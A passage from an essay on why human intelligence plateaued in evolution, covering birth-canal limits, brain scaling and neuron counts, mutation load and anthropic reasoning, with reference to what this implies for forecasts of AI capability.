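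Their model is based on the difference between the size of the baby and the size of the birth canal. A tighter fit is better until the baby only just fits, because larger newborns survive better and a narrower pelvis may support the mother's organs better. Beyond that point the baby doesn't fit, and evolutionary fitness drops abruptly to zero. Because mothers and babies vary, some babies won't fit even when the average baby does. The population does best when the average fit is somewhat looser than the limit, but not so loose that every baby fits, since loosening it that much would lower the fitness of the other births.

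The stronger the benefit of a tight fit, the closer the best average lies to the edge and the more births fail, so researchers can estimate the benefit from the rate of failed births. If the baby is too big in 2–6% of births, the benefit in the model is 6–16% of average fitness for each SD of tighter fit. A second version includes men, who share the genes for large heads and narrow hips but don't risk dying in labour. Including them pulls the whole population closer to the edge, so a weaker benefit of 2–7% is enough to produce the same rate of failed births. The median strength of selection in studies of animal traits is 15% per SD, so neither these estimates nor the 6% in the worked example is unusual.

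This is the best quantitative support for the reply. The model shows that a weak offsetting advantage is enough to explain obstructed labour, even though obstructed labour looks like a sign of an enormous one. Much of that advantage may also have nothing to do with intelligence. Birth weight strongly predicts whether an infant survives, and Mitteroecker and colleagues say it is unclear whether selection for larger brains still contributes at all, given that brains have shrunk since the late Pleistocene.

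The numbers are still consistent with a large payoff to intelligence, though. If the whole benefit came from cleverer children, and one SD of tighter fit is treated as one SD of brain size, then dividing the full range of 2–16% by 0.25, as before, gives 8–64% per SD of ability. The upper end would be a huge payoff, but it is surely too high, because the survival of larger babies accounts for some of the benefit. We can't tell how much from the birth data alone.

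Caesarean sections offer a rough test because they can save mothers and babies when the baby's head is too big for the birth canal. If the limit was binding, heads should now be growing or pelvises narrowing. For the same reason, Friedman expected Caesareans to raise average intelligence, other things being equal. Mitteroecker and colleagues predicted that over two generations the share of babies too big for the birth canal would rise by 9–20% of its earlier level. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from the Austrian institute where two of the model's creators work, reports that a comparison of Swiss birth records from 1896–1939 with French ones from 2011–2013 supports the prediction.

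The predicted change in the fit between head and pelvis is slow, at 0.02–0.04 SD per generation. If heads and pelvises vary equally and independently, average ability would rise by at most about a fifth of an IQ point per generation, even if the whole change went into larger heads. Removing the limit on birth size entirely would raise intelligence little within any period that matters to a forecaster, although the gains could add up over thousands of years.

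### Limits without a price, and brains out of balance

The argument works only if small mutations can relax the limit at a finite sacrifice, p. For the speed of neurons, p is effectively infinite. The argument therefore counts against the claim that hip size and food supply kept a large payoff from greater intelligence out of reach, but not against the same claim about slow biological parts.

Brain size can change in small steps. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* describes guppies bred for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, and they also differed in cognitive ability.

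Patel asked the geneticist David Reich the same question in 2026, and Reich said much the same of humans. For traits that depend on many genes, he argued, the population already contains enough variation to reach a new average within hundreds or thousands of years. He thought there was "more room at the top" for intelligence, as there is for height, but that reaching it would probably mean sacrificing other things. On this view, which Shulman shares, humans could have evolved to be cleverer but didn't because of the tradeoffs.

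The argument also assumes that brains had reached equilibrium. A reader of Friedman's first post rejected this, arguing that hominin brains have been growing exponentially for at least three million years. While brains are still evolving to be larger, their benefits exceed their drawbacks, and the ceiling does not apply. The shrinkage since the ice ages counts against the reader's claim, but shrinking brains are not obviously in equilibrium either.

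The formula for the response to selection lets us estimate how far brain size could have been from equilibrium. Suppose larger brains had a net fitness advantage of 0.1% per standard deviation (SD), with a heritability of 0.5 and generations of 25 years. The average brain would then grow by two SD, or about 20%, over 100,000 years. No such growth took place, so unless new mutations or worsening nutrition cancelled the effect of selection, the net advantage of a larger brain must have averaged close to zero or less. A population can lag behind for a few thousand years after its way of life changes, as with the adoption of farming, but a large advantage could not have gone unexploited through the late Pleistocene.

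The benefit before costs could still have been large, and its size depends on the prices in the worked example.

### Returns far from the optimum

Selection acts only on differences between variants that exist at the same time. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) describes an equilibrium as typically a local maximum, so fitness falls just beyond it but could rise again much further on. The imaginary animal loses fitness if its brain grows from 300 to 400 millilitres. Even if a brain of 1,000 millilitres would let it cook, farm and raise five more offspring, its descendants would never reach that size, because they would first have to pass through sizes that leave fewer young.

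Our own ancestors show how misleading the local balance can be. The apes from which hominins descend had brains about as large as a chimpanzee's. Someone applying Shulman's reasoning to them would have been right that a slightly cleverer ape had little to gain, but badly wrong to conclude that a brain three times the size was worth little, since the descendants that acquired one spread over the whole planet. Shulman explains in the same interview that evolution has no foresight, and that language and technology later raised the return on intelligence by giving each brain far more to learn, which favoured larger brains.

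A defender of the modest-payoff view can answer that circumstances changed along with brains. Extra intelligence brought in more food because hands could make tools and groups could teach. Without these, it might have stayed nearly useless. The case of the apes therefore shows that a modest return at one time and place is compatible with an enormous one later, but not that intelligence alone becomes valuable past some threshold.

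Friedman's comparison with giraffes is another reason for caution. If every other giraffe is twelve feet tall, one that is eighteen feet tall has all the high leaves to itself. As more giraffes grow tall, those leaves run short, until the advantage of a longer neck only just makes up for its disadvantages. If intelligence works like this, its marginal benefit is modest partly because so many people are already intelligent, and the first few intelligent people would have gained far more.

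Patel had AI in mind when he questioned Reich, and remarked that developers don't also have to give their systems a powerful immune system. A designer who doesn't face the body's tradeoffs can continue past the point where evolution stopped. In hunter-gatherer conditions, the first steps past that point would have brought fitness gains no larger than the losses that stopped evolution there, perhaps a few percent per SD. Beyond those steps, we can't tell from the human equilibrium whether the gains shrink or grow.

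## The case that larger brains add less and less thinking

Brains would also have stopped growing if extra tissue no longer added much ability. In that case, the width of the pelvis and the value of cleverness to a hunter would have mattered little. Jacob Cannell argued for this explanation in the LessWrong debate about brain efficiency, in reply to a critic who had argued that the birth canal limited brain size.

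### Animals with bigger brains than ours

Whales and elephants long ago escaped the limit that the birth canal places on brain size. A blue whale is born the size of a hippo, and an adult's brain is only 0.007% of its body mass. Yet Cannell estimated that this brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human or elephant brain. He reasoned that if neuron counts in three separate lineages levelled off within a factor of ten of one another, more neurons had probably stopped being useful. In what he called quick theories, he suggested that signals might take too long to cross a larger brain, or that a single body might offer too few channels for sensing and acting.

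Cannell seems right that whales could power more neurons. A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts, so a trillion neurons would need about 230 watts. A resting 100-tonne mammal uses around 19,000 watts, by the usual rule relating metabolism to body mass. Ten times as many neurons would therefore raise the whale's energy needs by about 1%, while a 10% larger human brain would raise ours by 2%. Durham University's *Bigger animals don't always have the biggest brains relative to body size* (2024) reports a similar pattern across mammals, in which brain size rises with body size but levels off among the largest species.

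Total neuron counts can be misleading because most of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. They suspect that these neurons process signals from the trunk and from the very low-pitched calls elephants make. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which does most of what we would call thinking, weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many neurons.

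Estimates of the number of cortical neurons in whales differ widely. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology, which counts cells in small samples of tissue and scales up. They estimated 37.2 billion cortical neurons from ten pilot whales, almost twice the human number by the same method. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, instead ground half a brain into an even suspension and counted the cell nuclei. They got 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with an earlier stereology estimate of 12.8 billion for the same species, and they expect only about 3 billion in a pilot whale.

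| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (12.8 billion by stereology) |
| Pilot whale | 3.1–4.6 kg | no count | 37.2 billion by stereology (about 3 billion predicted) |

Human counts vary as well, with averages from 10 to 21 billion in the three studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares.

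Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high whale figures to sparse sampling, since stereologists counted only about 200 neurons per brain. But sparse sampling should make estimates scatter, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. The low count comes from one animal, and it would be too low if the antibody used to mark neurons missed many of the whale's. Still, it fits a pattern that holds across dozens of other mammals, so it is more likely to be right.

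If the low counts are right, elephants and whales have far fewer cortical neurons than humans, and there was no common ceiling that all three lineages reached. If pilot whales have twice as many as humans, Cannell's case is stronger, because the extra neurons have not made them cleverer than people.

Elephants may also have had less to gain from larger brains than our ancestors did. In most mammals, cortical neurons get bigger as the brain does, so each extra kilogram holds fewer of them. Primates largely avoid this. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Douglas Fox's article, reports that an owl monkey has twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice the neurons. Among rodents, a brain with twice the mass has only 60% more neurons. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

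An elephant with a cleverer brain would still have had no hands or language to use it with. Elephant intelligence could have plateaued because more of it did little for fitness, even if more cortex would have made elephants much better thinkers. Cannell's comparison can't distinguish this explanation from diminishing cognitive returns on brain size, since either would leave elephants with the brains they have.

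### Too little experience to fill a bigger brain

Cannell's other argument, that the human brain is already too big for one lifetime's experience, rests on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022 while measuring how performance depends on the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from. The researchers fitted a formula for the model's prediction error:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

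N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, D is the amount of training data, and E, A and B are constants. A bigger network shrinks only the middle term. Once that term is small, making the network even bigger hardly helps unless it also gets more data. If lifespan fixes D, larger brains should run into the same problem.

Another commenter doubted that a formula fitted to language models would carry over to neurons, or to the way people learn. The same commenter pointed out that extra neurons could still be useful even if a learner would gain more from extra data. In the formula, doubling N removes about a fifth of the middle term, however large N already is.

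Applying the formula to people also requires knowing what counts as a piece of data. Under the Chinchilla results, a model should train on about 20 pieces of text, each a word or part of one, for every connection. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so a brain trained this way would need two million pieces of data a second. A single retina sends the brain around ten million bits a second, so people get more than enough data if each bit counts as a piece. If each word counts as one instead, they get only about a millionth of what they need. The commenter doubted that anyone could estimate such conversions to within a factor of ten.

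The argument also fits poorly with history. Like Shulman, Cannell thought that language and culture had made larger brains worth having by giving each child more to learn. If experience limits useful brain size, that limit should have risen further as knowledge accumulated. But brains have shrunk since the ice ages, even though human knowledge has grown enormously.

### Wires, delays and noise

The physics of nerve fibres gives better reasons to expect diminishing returns. Communication uses four-fifths of the human cortex's energy, and it gets harder as brains grow. Neurons in a larger brain are further apart, so the fibres that carry signals between them, called axons, have to be longer. Signals then take longer to arrive unless the axons are also thicker, because thicker axons carry signals faster.

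The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its signals by only about 40%, so speed rises roughly with the square root of width. Suppose a brain doubles in volume and its long-distance signals must take no longer to arrive. The brain is now 26% wider, so the signals must travel 26% faster, which requires axons that are 59% thicker. Each long connection then uses twice as much energy and takes up 3.2 times as much space, while the brain has only doubled in volume.

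Larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to prevent longer delays, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. They also divide into more specialised areas, with few long links between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards this division of labour as a way of coping with the shortage of connections, though biologists used to take it as a mark of intelligence. Despite these compromises, wiring fills a greater share of larger brains.

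The lost connections probably matter for thinking. Scientific American describes two brain-imaging studies of how brain areas communicate. In one, people whose brain areas communicate by shorter routes had higher IQs. In the other, which included only 29 people, those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory.

Smaller neurons would bring everything closer together, but axons are already about as thin as they can get. An axon fires when protein valves in its membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. Heat alone can open a channel. In a thick axon this does no harm, because many channels have to open together to start a signal. An axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few channels that a single accidental opening can set it off. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that the brain's thinnest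 axons probably misfire about six times a second. Slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

So neurons can't shrink much further, and adding more of them lengthens the wiring. It is harder to tell whether this was already a serious handicap at 1,500 millilitres. Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubts there is a hard limit and expects "a law of diminishing returns". The neuroscientist Michel Hofman estimated that the returns would run out at about 3,500 millilitres for a brain built like ours, more than two and a half times today's average. If that is anywhere near right, human brains stopped growing well before more tissue became useless, although each addition may have helped less than the one before.

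### Brain volume and test scores

Studies of living people give a direct but narrow measure of what extra brain tissue does. In 2005 Michael McDaniel pooled brain-scan studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Most later estimates are lower. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they selected and analysed the data in many other reasonable ways, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. A 2017 reanalysis had argued that the correlation was about 0.40 when the best intelligence tests were used, but it included only a fifth of the available samples.

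Pooled studies tend to overstate the link between brain size and intelligence, because researchers are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided this by registering their analysis in advance and running it on 13,608 British adults from UK Biobank, a large medical database. The correlation between brain size and reasoning scores was 0.19 after they allowed for sex, age, height and ancestry. Their reasoning test lasted only two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raised the figure to as much as 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a correlation of 0.276 for 18,426 people from the same database.

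Siblings usually grow up in the same home on similar food, so comparing them removes much of Yudkowsky's worry about nutrition. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher. After correction for measurement error, the correlation within families was 0.18 for brain volume and 0.19 for head circumference.

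Genetic evidence also suggests that brain size affects intelligence. In a review of such studies, Lee and Morris (2025) describe 24 genetic variants strongly linked to brain volume. For all 24, the version linked to a larger brain is also linked to a higher IQ. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, only 62% show the same pairing of higher IQ with a larger brain. We would expect this pattern if size is one of many things that affect intelligence. The match gets weaker in larger studies, though, and Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a stand-in for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

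The effect is small but not trivial. In Nave and colleagues' data, an extra 100 millilitres of brain is associated with 0.14 SD more ability, or about two IQ points. At that rate, a brain 10% larger than today's average would add 0.19 SD, compared with 0.25 in Shulman's arithmetic. Using the lower figure in the first row of the earlier worked example raises the maximum fitness benefit that one SD of ability could have had from 6% to about 8%.

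If larger brains bring diminishing returns, the line relating brain size to test scores should bend, with each extra 100 millilitres adding less to the scores of people with large brains than to those of people with small ones. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 doesn't show whether this happens, because it only compares the influence of size with that of everything else that varies between people. Nave and colleagues found a roughly straight line through the normal range, and signs that it flattens at both ends. Diminishing returns should flatten the line among the largest brains but steepen it among the smallest, so the flattening at the small end counts against this position. There are few people at either extreme, and some may have medical conditions that affect both brain size and test scores.

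We also can't rely on the line to predict the effect of doubling a brain's size. Extended that far, it predicts a gain of 1.9 SD, or 28 IQ points, close to Shulman's 30, but nobody in these studies had a brain anywhere near that large. The line is also unreliable when extended the other way. By the same slope, a person whose brain shrank to the size of a chimpanzee's would lose 925 millilitres and about 19 points, leaving an IQ of 81. Chimpanzees differ from people by far more than that, whether because their brains are wired differently or because the line bends sharply somewhere below the human range.

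Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain make up for size. If the human brain had doubled in size through evolution, those other features could also have adapted over thousands of generations, whereas a comparison of living people takes them as they are today.

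### When more of one ability harms another

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig proposed that better wiring might have had drawbacks because mental abilities trade off against one another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* summarises their examples. Ritalin and amphetamines help people who have trouble paying attention, but can make people with good attention perform worse. A driver has to notice many changing things and can concentrate too hard on one of them. People suffer from excessively vivid memories, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where a person can't stop remembering a terrible event. Hills concluded that a "supermind" is unlikely ever to exist.

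The examples don't support a claim that strong. The drug results suggest that attention works best at a certain level and that many people are already close to it. But a drug changes one part of the brain's chemistry, whereas evolution can alter several parts together. Post-traumatic stress is a failure to control one memory, which is different from being able to learn and recall more.

Hills and Hertwig's genetic example is Ashkenazi Jews, who they say have a high average IQ and who also have high rates of certain inherited nerve diseases, such as Tay-Sachs. They cite a study that attributes the scores to selection for intelligence over the past 2,000 years, and suggest that the diseases may be a side effect. Later genome studies favour the simpler explanation that the disease variants became common by chance, which can happen in a very small population. Ashkenazi Jews descend from a medieval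 population of only a few hundred people. Supporting Hills and Hertwig's suggestion would require showing that carriers of the disease variants score higher than their siblings who lack them.

If improving one mental ability usually harmed another, genetic variants that help on one kind of test should tend to hurt on others. Lee and Morris describe a 2021 study that found 27 places in the genome where a variant shifts performance on every test in the same direction. They caution that the volunteers in such genetic databases are not typical of the population. Still, some variants evidently improve thinking in general, and many people lack them. Either these variants do some harm outside the mind, or each one helps so little that selection has not yet spread it.

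## The case that evolution had not finished or could not get there

If selection has not yet spread the variants that help people think, human intelligence is not at an optimum. Civilization may have arisen while evolution was still increasing intelligence. Better brains may also have been possible but unreachable by natural selection, or new mutations may have damaged brains as fast as selection improved them. Any of these explanations would leave room for more intelligence, regardless of the width of the pelvis.

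### The first species over the threshold

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues from timing that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He writes that they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were the best adapted to it (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*).

Suppose average intelligence rises slowly over hundreds of thousands of years, and building a civilization requires some minimum level. Once a species passes that minimum, it develops farming, cities and science within about ten thousand years. That leaves little time for intelligence to rise further, so the species will still be close to the minimum when it starts to wonder about its own intelligence. The pseudonymous forum writer sway adds in *sway s shortform* that technology then removes the pressure for higher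 intelligence, so evolution produces little more than the minimum needed for civilization.

The argument rules out the human level of intelligence as an optimum only if intelligence was still rising when people crossed the threshold for starting a civilization. The people of Jebel Irhoud had brains of modern volume more than 250,000 years ago. If human intelligence had also levelled off by then, it stayed the same for a very long time before farming began, and something other than civilization stopped its rise. The threshold could then have fallen to the human level as knowledge accumulated or the climate improved. In this way, a species at evolutionary equilibrium could start a civilization and still be the least intelligent species capable of it.

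The timing of farming suggests something like this happened. People in the Fertile Crescent, Mexico and other unconnected regions took up farming within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. It is unlikely that they all became clever enough to farm at about the same time, so the change in climate is a better explanation.

People did not farm during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, perhaps because they were not yet clever enough. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a forum essay, proposes instead that they had to stay near lakes and rivers because they needed fish for a fatty acid used in brain development. It suggests that a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let people make this fatty acid from other foods. The essay offers another possible explanation for the delay, but doesn't establish that people were already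 as clever as we are.

### What every civilization would observe

The question of why intelligence stopped can come up only where intelligence evolved far enough for someone to ask it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) analyzes how this affects what we can infer from our own history. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilization that evolved will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

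Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people exist or a thousand. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists, so your existence is not evidence about how the coin landed. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour hypotheses with more observers, which makes the thousand a hundred times as likely as the ten. Applied to planets, this makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, even before considering fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little evidence.

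People who reject the second assumption need evidence that observers would not see automatically, and other clever animals provide some. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use separately from us, and our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. We could have existed without these abilities evolving in other animals, so they were probably not very hard to evolve. The absence of another species as intelligent as us is much weaker evidence that the last part of the path to human intelligence was hard. Humans took over the niche of the dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions, so the first species to reach our level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

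Shulman and Bostrom also argue from timing, using an analogy from Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and some of the locks would normally take much longer than that. In the rare cases where the person succeeds, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, and about as much time is left at the end.

Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, which suggests that our ancestors passed only a handful of steps as improbable as the hard locks. Seven such steps would be roughly 600 million years apart. The 6 million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees' is only 1% of that, so at most one step is likely to have happened since the split.

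The evolution of humans from apes therefore probably did not depend much on extraordinary luck. But this reasoning applies only to the steps evolution has already taken. The next step could be very improbable, because nobody needs to have taken it to ask the question.

### Improvements that selection could not reach

Bostrom and colleagues give three possible answers to why a proposed improvement to human beings has not already evolved. One is that evolution failed to produce a useful trait, which can happen in several ways. Biology cannot make some things, such as silicon chips. Other traits would require passing through worse designs first. For example, people might have been better off without an appendix, which can become fatally infected. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection against appendicitis may keep the organ from disappearing.

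A useful change that needs two mutations at once is almost as unreachable. A given letter of human DNA changes in very roughly one birth in 50 million. In a population with a million births per generation, a particular mutation turns up about every 50 generations, but two particular mutations turn up in the same newborn only once in 2.5 billion generations. If the first mutation is harmless on its own, it can persist until the second arrives. If it is harmful, selection will usually remove it before then, whereas an engineer can work backwards from the goal and make both changes together.

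Most natural selection also acts on traits other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the continuing competition between immune systems and parasites, and the repeated removal of mutations that are reliably lethal. These are reasons to expect that engineers could search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did, but they don't show that evolution could no longer improve human brains.

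Even a mutation that helps from the start can take a long time to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% fitness advantage takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. That is about 230,000 years, nearly the whole history of our species, so many helpful mutations may still be rare.

Average ability can rise much faster than any single mutation spreads because, as Reich argued, the population already contains the variation it needs. With a heritability of 0.5, as before, even an advantage of 1% per SD would raise the average by one SD in 5,000 years. So slow evolution alone can't explain a level that stayed the same for 200,000 years. It better explains the period since farming changed what people needed to be good at. The rise in polygenic scores that ancient DNA seems to show would fit that explanation.

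### New mutations against selection

Each person inherits about 70 new mutations, and half of our genes code for the nervous system, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*. Many mutations do nothing, but far more of the rest do harm than good. Selection removes a harmful mutation when its carriers leave fewer descendants. The number of harmful mutations in the population settles where selection removes them as fast as new ones arise, which geneticists call mutation–selection balance. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes intelligence as a large target for mutations, because so many genes affect it.

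A simple model shows how much ability this could cost. Suppose that the average baby has U new mutations that lower ability, and that each reduces fitness by a fraction s. At balance, the average person carries U/s of them. If each lowers ability by d SD, and each SD is worth a fraction b of fitness, then s is b × d, and the total loss of ability is:

(U/s) × d = U/b

The total loss of ability doesn't depend on how much harm each mutation does, because milder mutations survive longer and accumulate in greater numbers. If one baby in ten has a new mutation that lowers ability, and each SD of ability raises fitness by 5%, the average person is 2 SD below what a mutation-free genome would give. If each SD raises fitness by only 1%, the loss is 10 SD. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and the loss is smaller than these figures if the mutations also harm the rest of the body, since selection then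 removes them sooner.

Shulman made the same point without the algebra in his interview with Patel. Selection removes harmful mutations fastest when they affect the traits that matter most for survival. If resistance to malaria saves more lives than being a slightly cleverer hunter, mutations that weaken resistance will disappear first, and those that slightly impair thinking will remain. Adapting to new foods could do further damage, because a variant that helps people digest milk or bread can carry along harmful variants near it in the genome.

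A heavy mutation load requires that intelligence had only a modest payoff, so the two explanations are compatible. But with such a load, average intelligence could be far below what human biology allows, even without a tradeoff holding it there.

Genetic studies confirm that such mutations exist and lower ability. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* covers 321,843 people in UK Biobank. Those with more rare variants that damage proteins had less schooling, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* reports that the more strongly selection acts against broken copies of a gene, the more those copies lower reasoning ability. This doesn't prove that selection removes these copies because they lower intelligence, since the same genes may be needed for other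 things.

*The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* found no link between ability and the number of rare protein-altering variants a person carries. The UK Biobank effects were strongest for the most damaging variants in the genes least able to tolerate damage, and a simple count would dilute their effect by including many harmless variants. None of these studies measures how much the full load of harmful variants lowers average ability.

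### What variation in brain size implies about past selection

Miller and Penke (2007), in *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, looked for traces of past selection in how much brain size varies. Their measure is the spread due to genes as a percentage of the average:

100 × (SD ÷ mean) × √heritability

Brain-scan data give a mean brain volume of 1,261 millilitres, a standard deviation of 104 millilitres and a heritability of 0.89. From these values, the genetic standard deviation is about 7.8% of the mean. The comparable figures are about 10% for lung volume, 17.5% for knee cartilage and 24.7% for the thyroid gland. The brain's figure was the lowest found for any organ volume.

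Traits that many genes affect and that selection has recently pushed upward tend to vary a lot. Brain size varies little, which suggests that selection favoured the average and acted against both extremes. Miller and Penke thought the reason might be difficult births or the need for a brain that develops reliably. The evidence therefore points towards equilibrium in brain size rather than unfinished evolution.

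Miller and Penke found it hard to reconcile unchanged head size with signs that selection had favoured higher intelligence, because brain size and intelligence had a correlation of 0.42 in the studies they pooled. Pietschnig and colleagues later estimated the correlation at 0.24. This removes much of the difficulty, because with a link that weak, intelligence could have risen while heads stayed the same size.

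Intelligence may have a very different genetic history from brain size. Miller and Penke point out that the children of close relatives have lower average IQ scores. Such children more often inherit two damaged copies of the same gene, so lower scores are what we would expect if harmful mutations were common. But IQ has no true zero, so nobody can calculate the same percentage for it and compare the two traits.

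### Exceptional people with ordinary heads

About one person in 740 has an IQ of at least 145, which is 3 SD above average. Given a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, people at that level should have brains that are, on average, 0.72 SD (about 75 millilitres) larger than the population average. Nearly a quarter of the whole population has brains at least that large, and almost a quarter of people with IQs that high should have smaller brains than average. At the rate Nave and colleagues measured, gaining 3 SD in IQ from brain size alone would take more than 2,000 extra millilitres.

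Heads small enough to fit through the birth canal can evidently hold exceptional minds. If ability can rise by 3 SD in a skull of ordinary size, skull size is not what keeps average ability from being higher. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the physical-limits position. It also makes it unlikely that every route to greater ability passes through a worse design, since people exist at every level between the average and the exceptional.

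Exceptional people don't need unusual genes. If the genome had 10,000 places where a person had an even chance of inheriting the version that helps thinking, the average person would have 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation (SD) of 50. Someone 3 SD above average would have 5,150, or 51.5%, and would still lack the other 48.5%. The reading-group notes *SRG 4* summarise Bostrom as thinking, for this reason, that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One proposed method is to "spell-check" embryos by removing their harmful mutations.

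One reply is that such people owe their ability to rare combinations of variants that work well only together. Each parent passes on only half of their genes, which breaks up the combination, so selection can't easily make it common. But a commenter on the reading-group notes pointed out that most of the heritable variation comes from variants whose effects add up, and selection can act on those.

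The other reply is that the helpful variants have hidden drawbacks, which *How minimal is our intelligence?* calls "Algernon's Law". If a variant raises IQ but a large share of people still lack it, it probably has some drawback, because otherwise it would have displaced the alternative. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* argues the opposite, that very few tradeoffs keep higher ability from being an advantage. People with higher scores also tend to live longer and be healthier.

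Good health among clever people is weaker evidence than it looks that greater intelligence does no harm to the rest of the body. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, because they have more money, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Similarly, people with few harmful mutations could have both better brains and better health, even if any particular change that improved the brain would harm the rest of the body. Studies in rich countries would also miss any harm that appears only in a famine.

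The drawbacks could also be tiny. If a variant raises ability by 0.01 SD, and a full SD raises fitness by 1%, the variant's advantage is 0.01%. A side effect that reduced fitness by the same amount would be enough to stop it spreading, and no study of living people could detect so small an effect. Even without a side effect, the variant would take about 2.3 million years to go from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half. The fact that many people lack it therefore doesn't prove that it has a drawback.

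## The case that reproductive payoff is the wrong measure

People who hold this fifth position accept that the reproductive payoff of extra intelligence was modest, but deny that we can infer much about technology from it. Natural selection favors intelligence only insofar as it leads to more descendants, whereas forecasters of AI care about the technological return, or what extra intelligence adds to invention and output. Even if Shulman is right that a slightly cleverer forager would have raised hardly any more children, a slightly cleverer engineer might still invent appreciably more machines.

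### Why we have not already evolved it

The position owes a lot to a debate about improving human beings with drugs or genetic changes. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, proposed asking of any such improvement why we have not already evolved to be that way. Evolution built organs that no engineer can match, so a simple change that looks like an improvement may well have a hidden flaw. They called this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. In the 2021 revision, Bostrom and colleagues give three kinds of answer that would meet it:

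- **Altered tradeoffs.** Conditions have changed since our bodies evolved, so a change that once did more harm than good may now be worthwhile.
- **Evolutionary incapacity.** The change would have helped our ancestors, but evolution could not produce it or had not yet done so.
- **Value discordance.** The change does not help people reproduce, but we want it for other reasons.

None of these answers requires us to be better engineers than evolution. A mediocre mechanic who could never design a BMW could still adapt one to a purpose its designers didn't have in mind, such as collecting rainwater.

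Brain size is a good example of a trait whose evolutionary tradeoffs have changed. Food was often scarce for our ancestors and is now plentiful in rich countries. Caesarean sections have partly removed the limit on the size of a newborn's head. Longer growth after birth would also have allowed a larger brain, and delaying maturity is now much less risky. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think a treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, could meet the challenge.

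But cheap food and safe surgery only remove the drawbacks of a larger brain. In the earlier example, a brain 10% larger reduced fitness by 1.5% through hunger and difficult births, so at equilibrium its benefits raised fitness by at most 1.5%. If both drawbacks disappeared, the net gain would be no more than 1.5%. The gain could be large only if the benefits of thinking had also grown.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that modern societies seem to reward abstract reasoning more than forager life did, and that there has been little selection specifically for reading or formal mathematics. They would not be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved both, perhaps by taking cortex away from smell, navigation or the planning of movement. Human attention may also be poorly suited to modern work, since foragers had to keep watching for predators and enemies, while office workers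 have to look at a spreadsheet for hours. If this is right, the human brain is far from the best one of its size for doing science. However, the claim about mathematics is a conjecture, and nobody has yet found the minor changes it requires.

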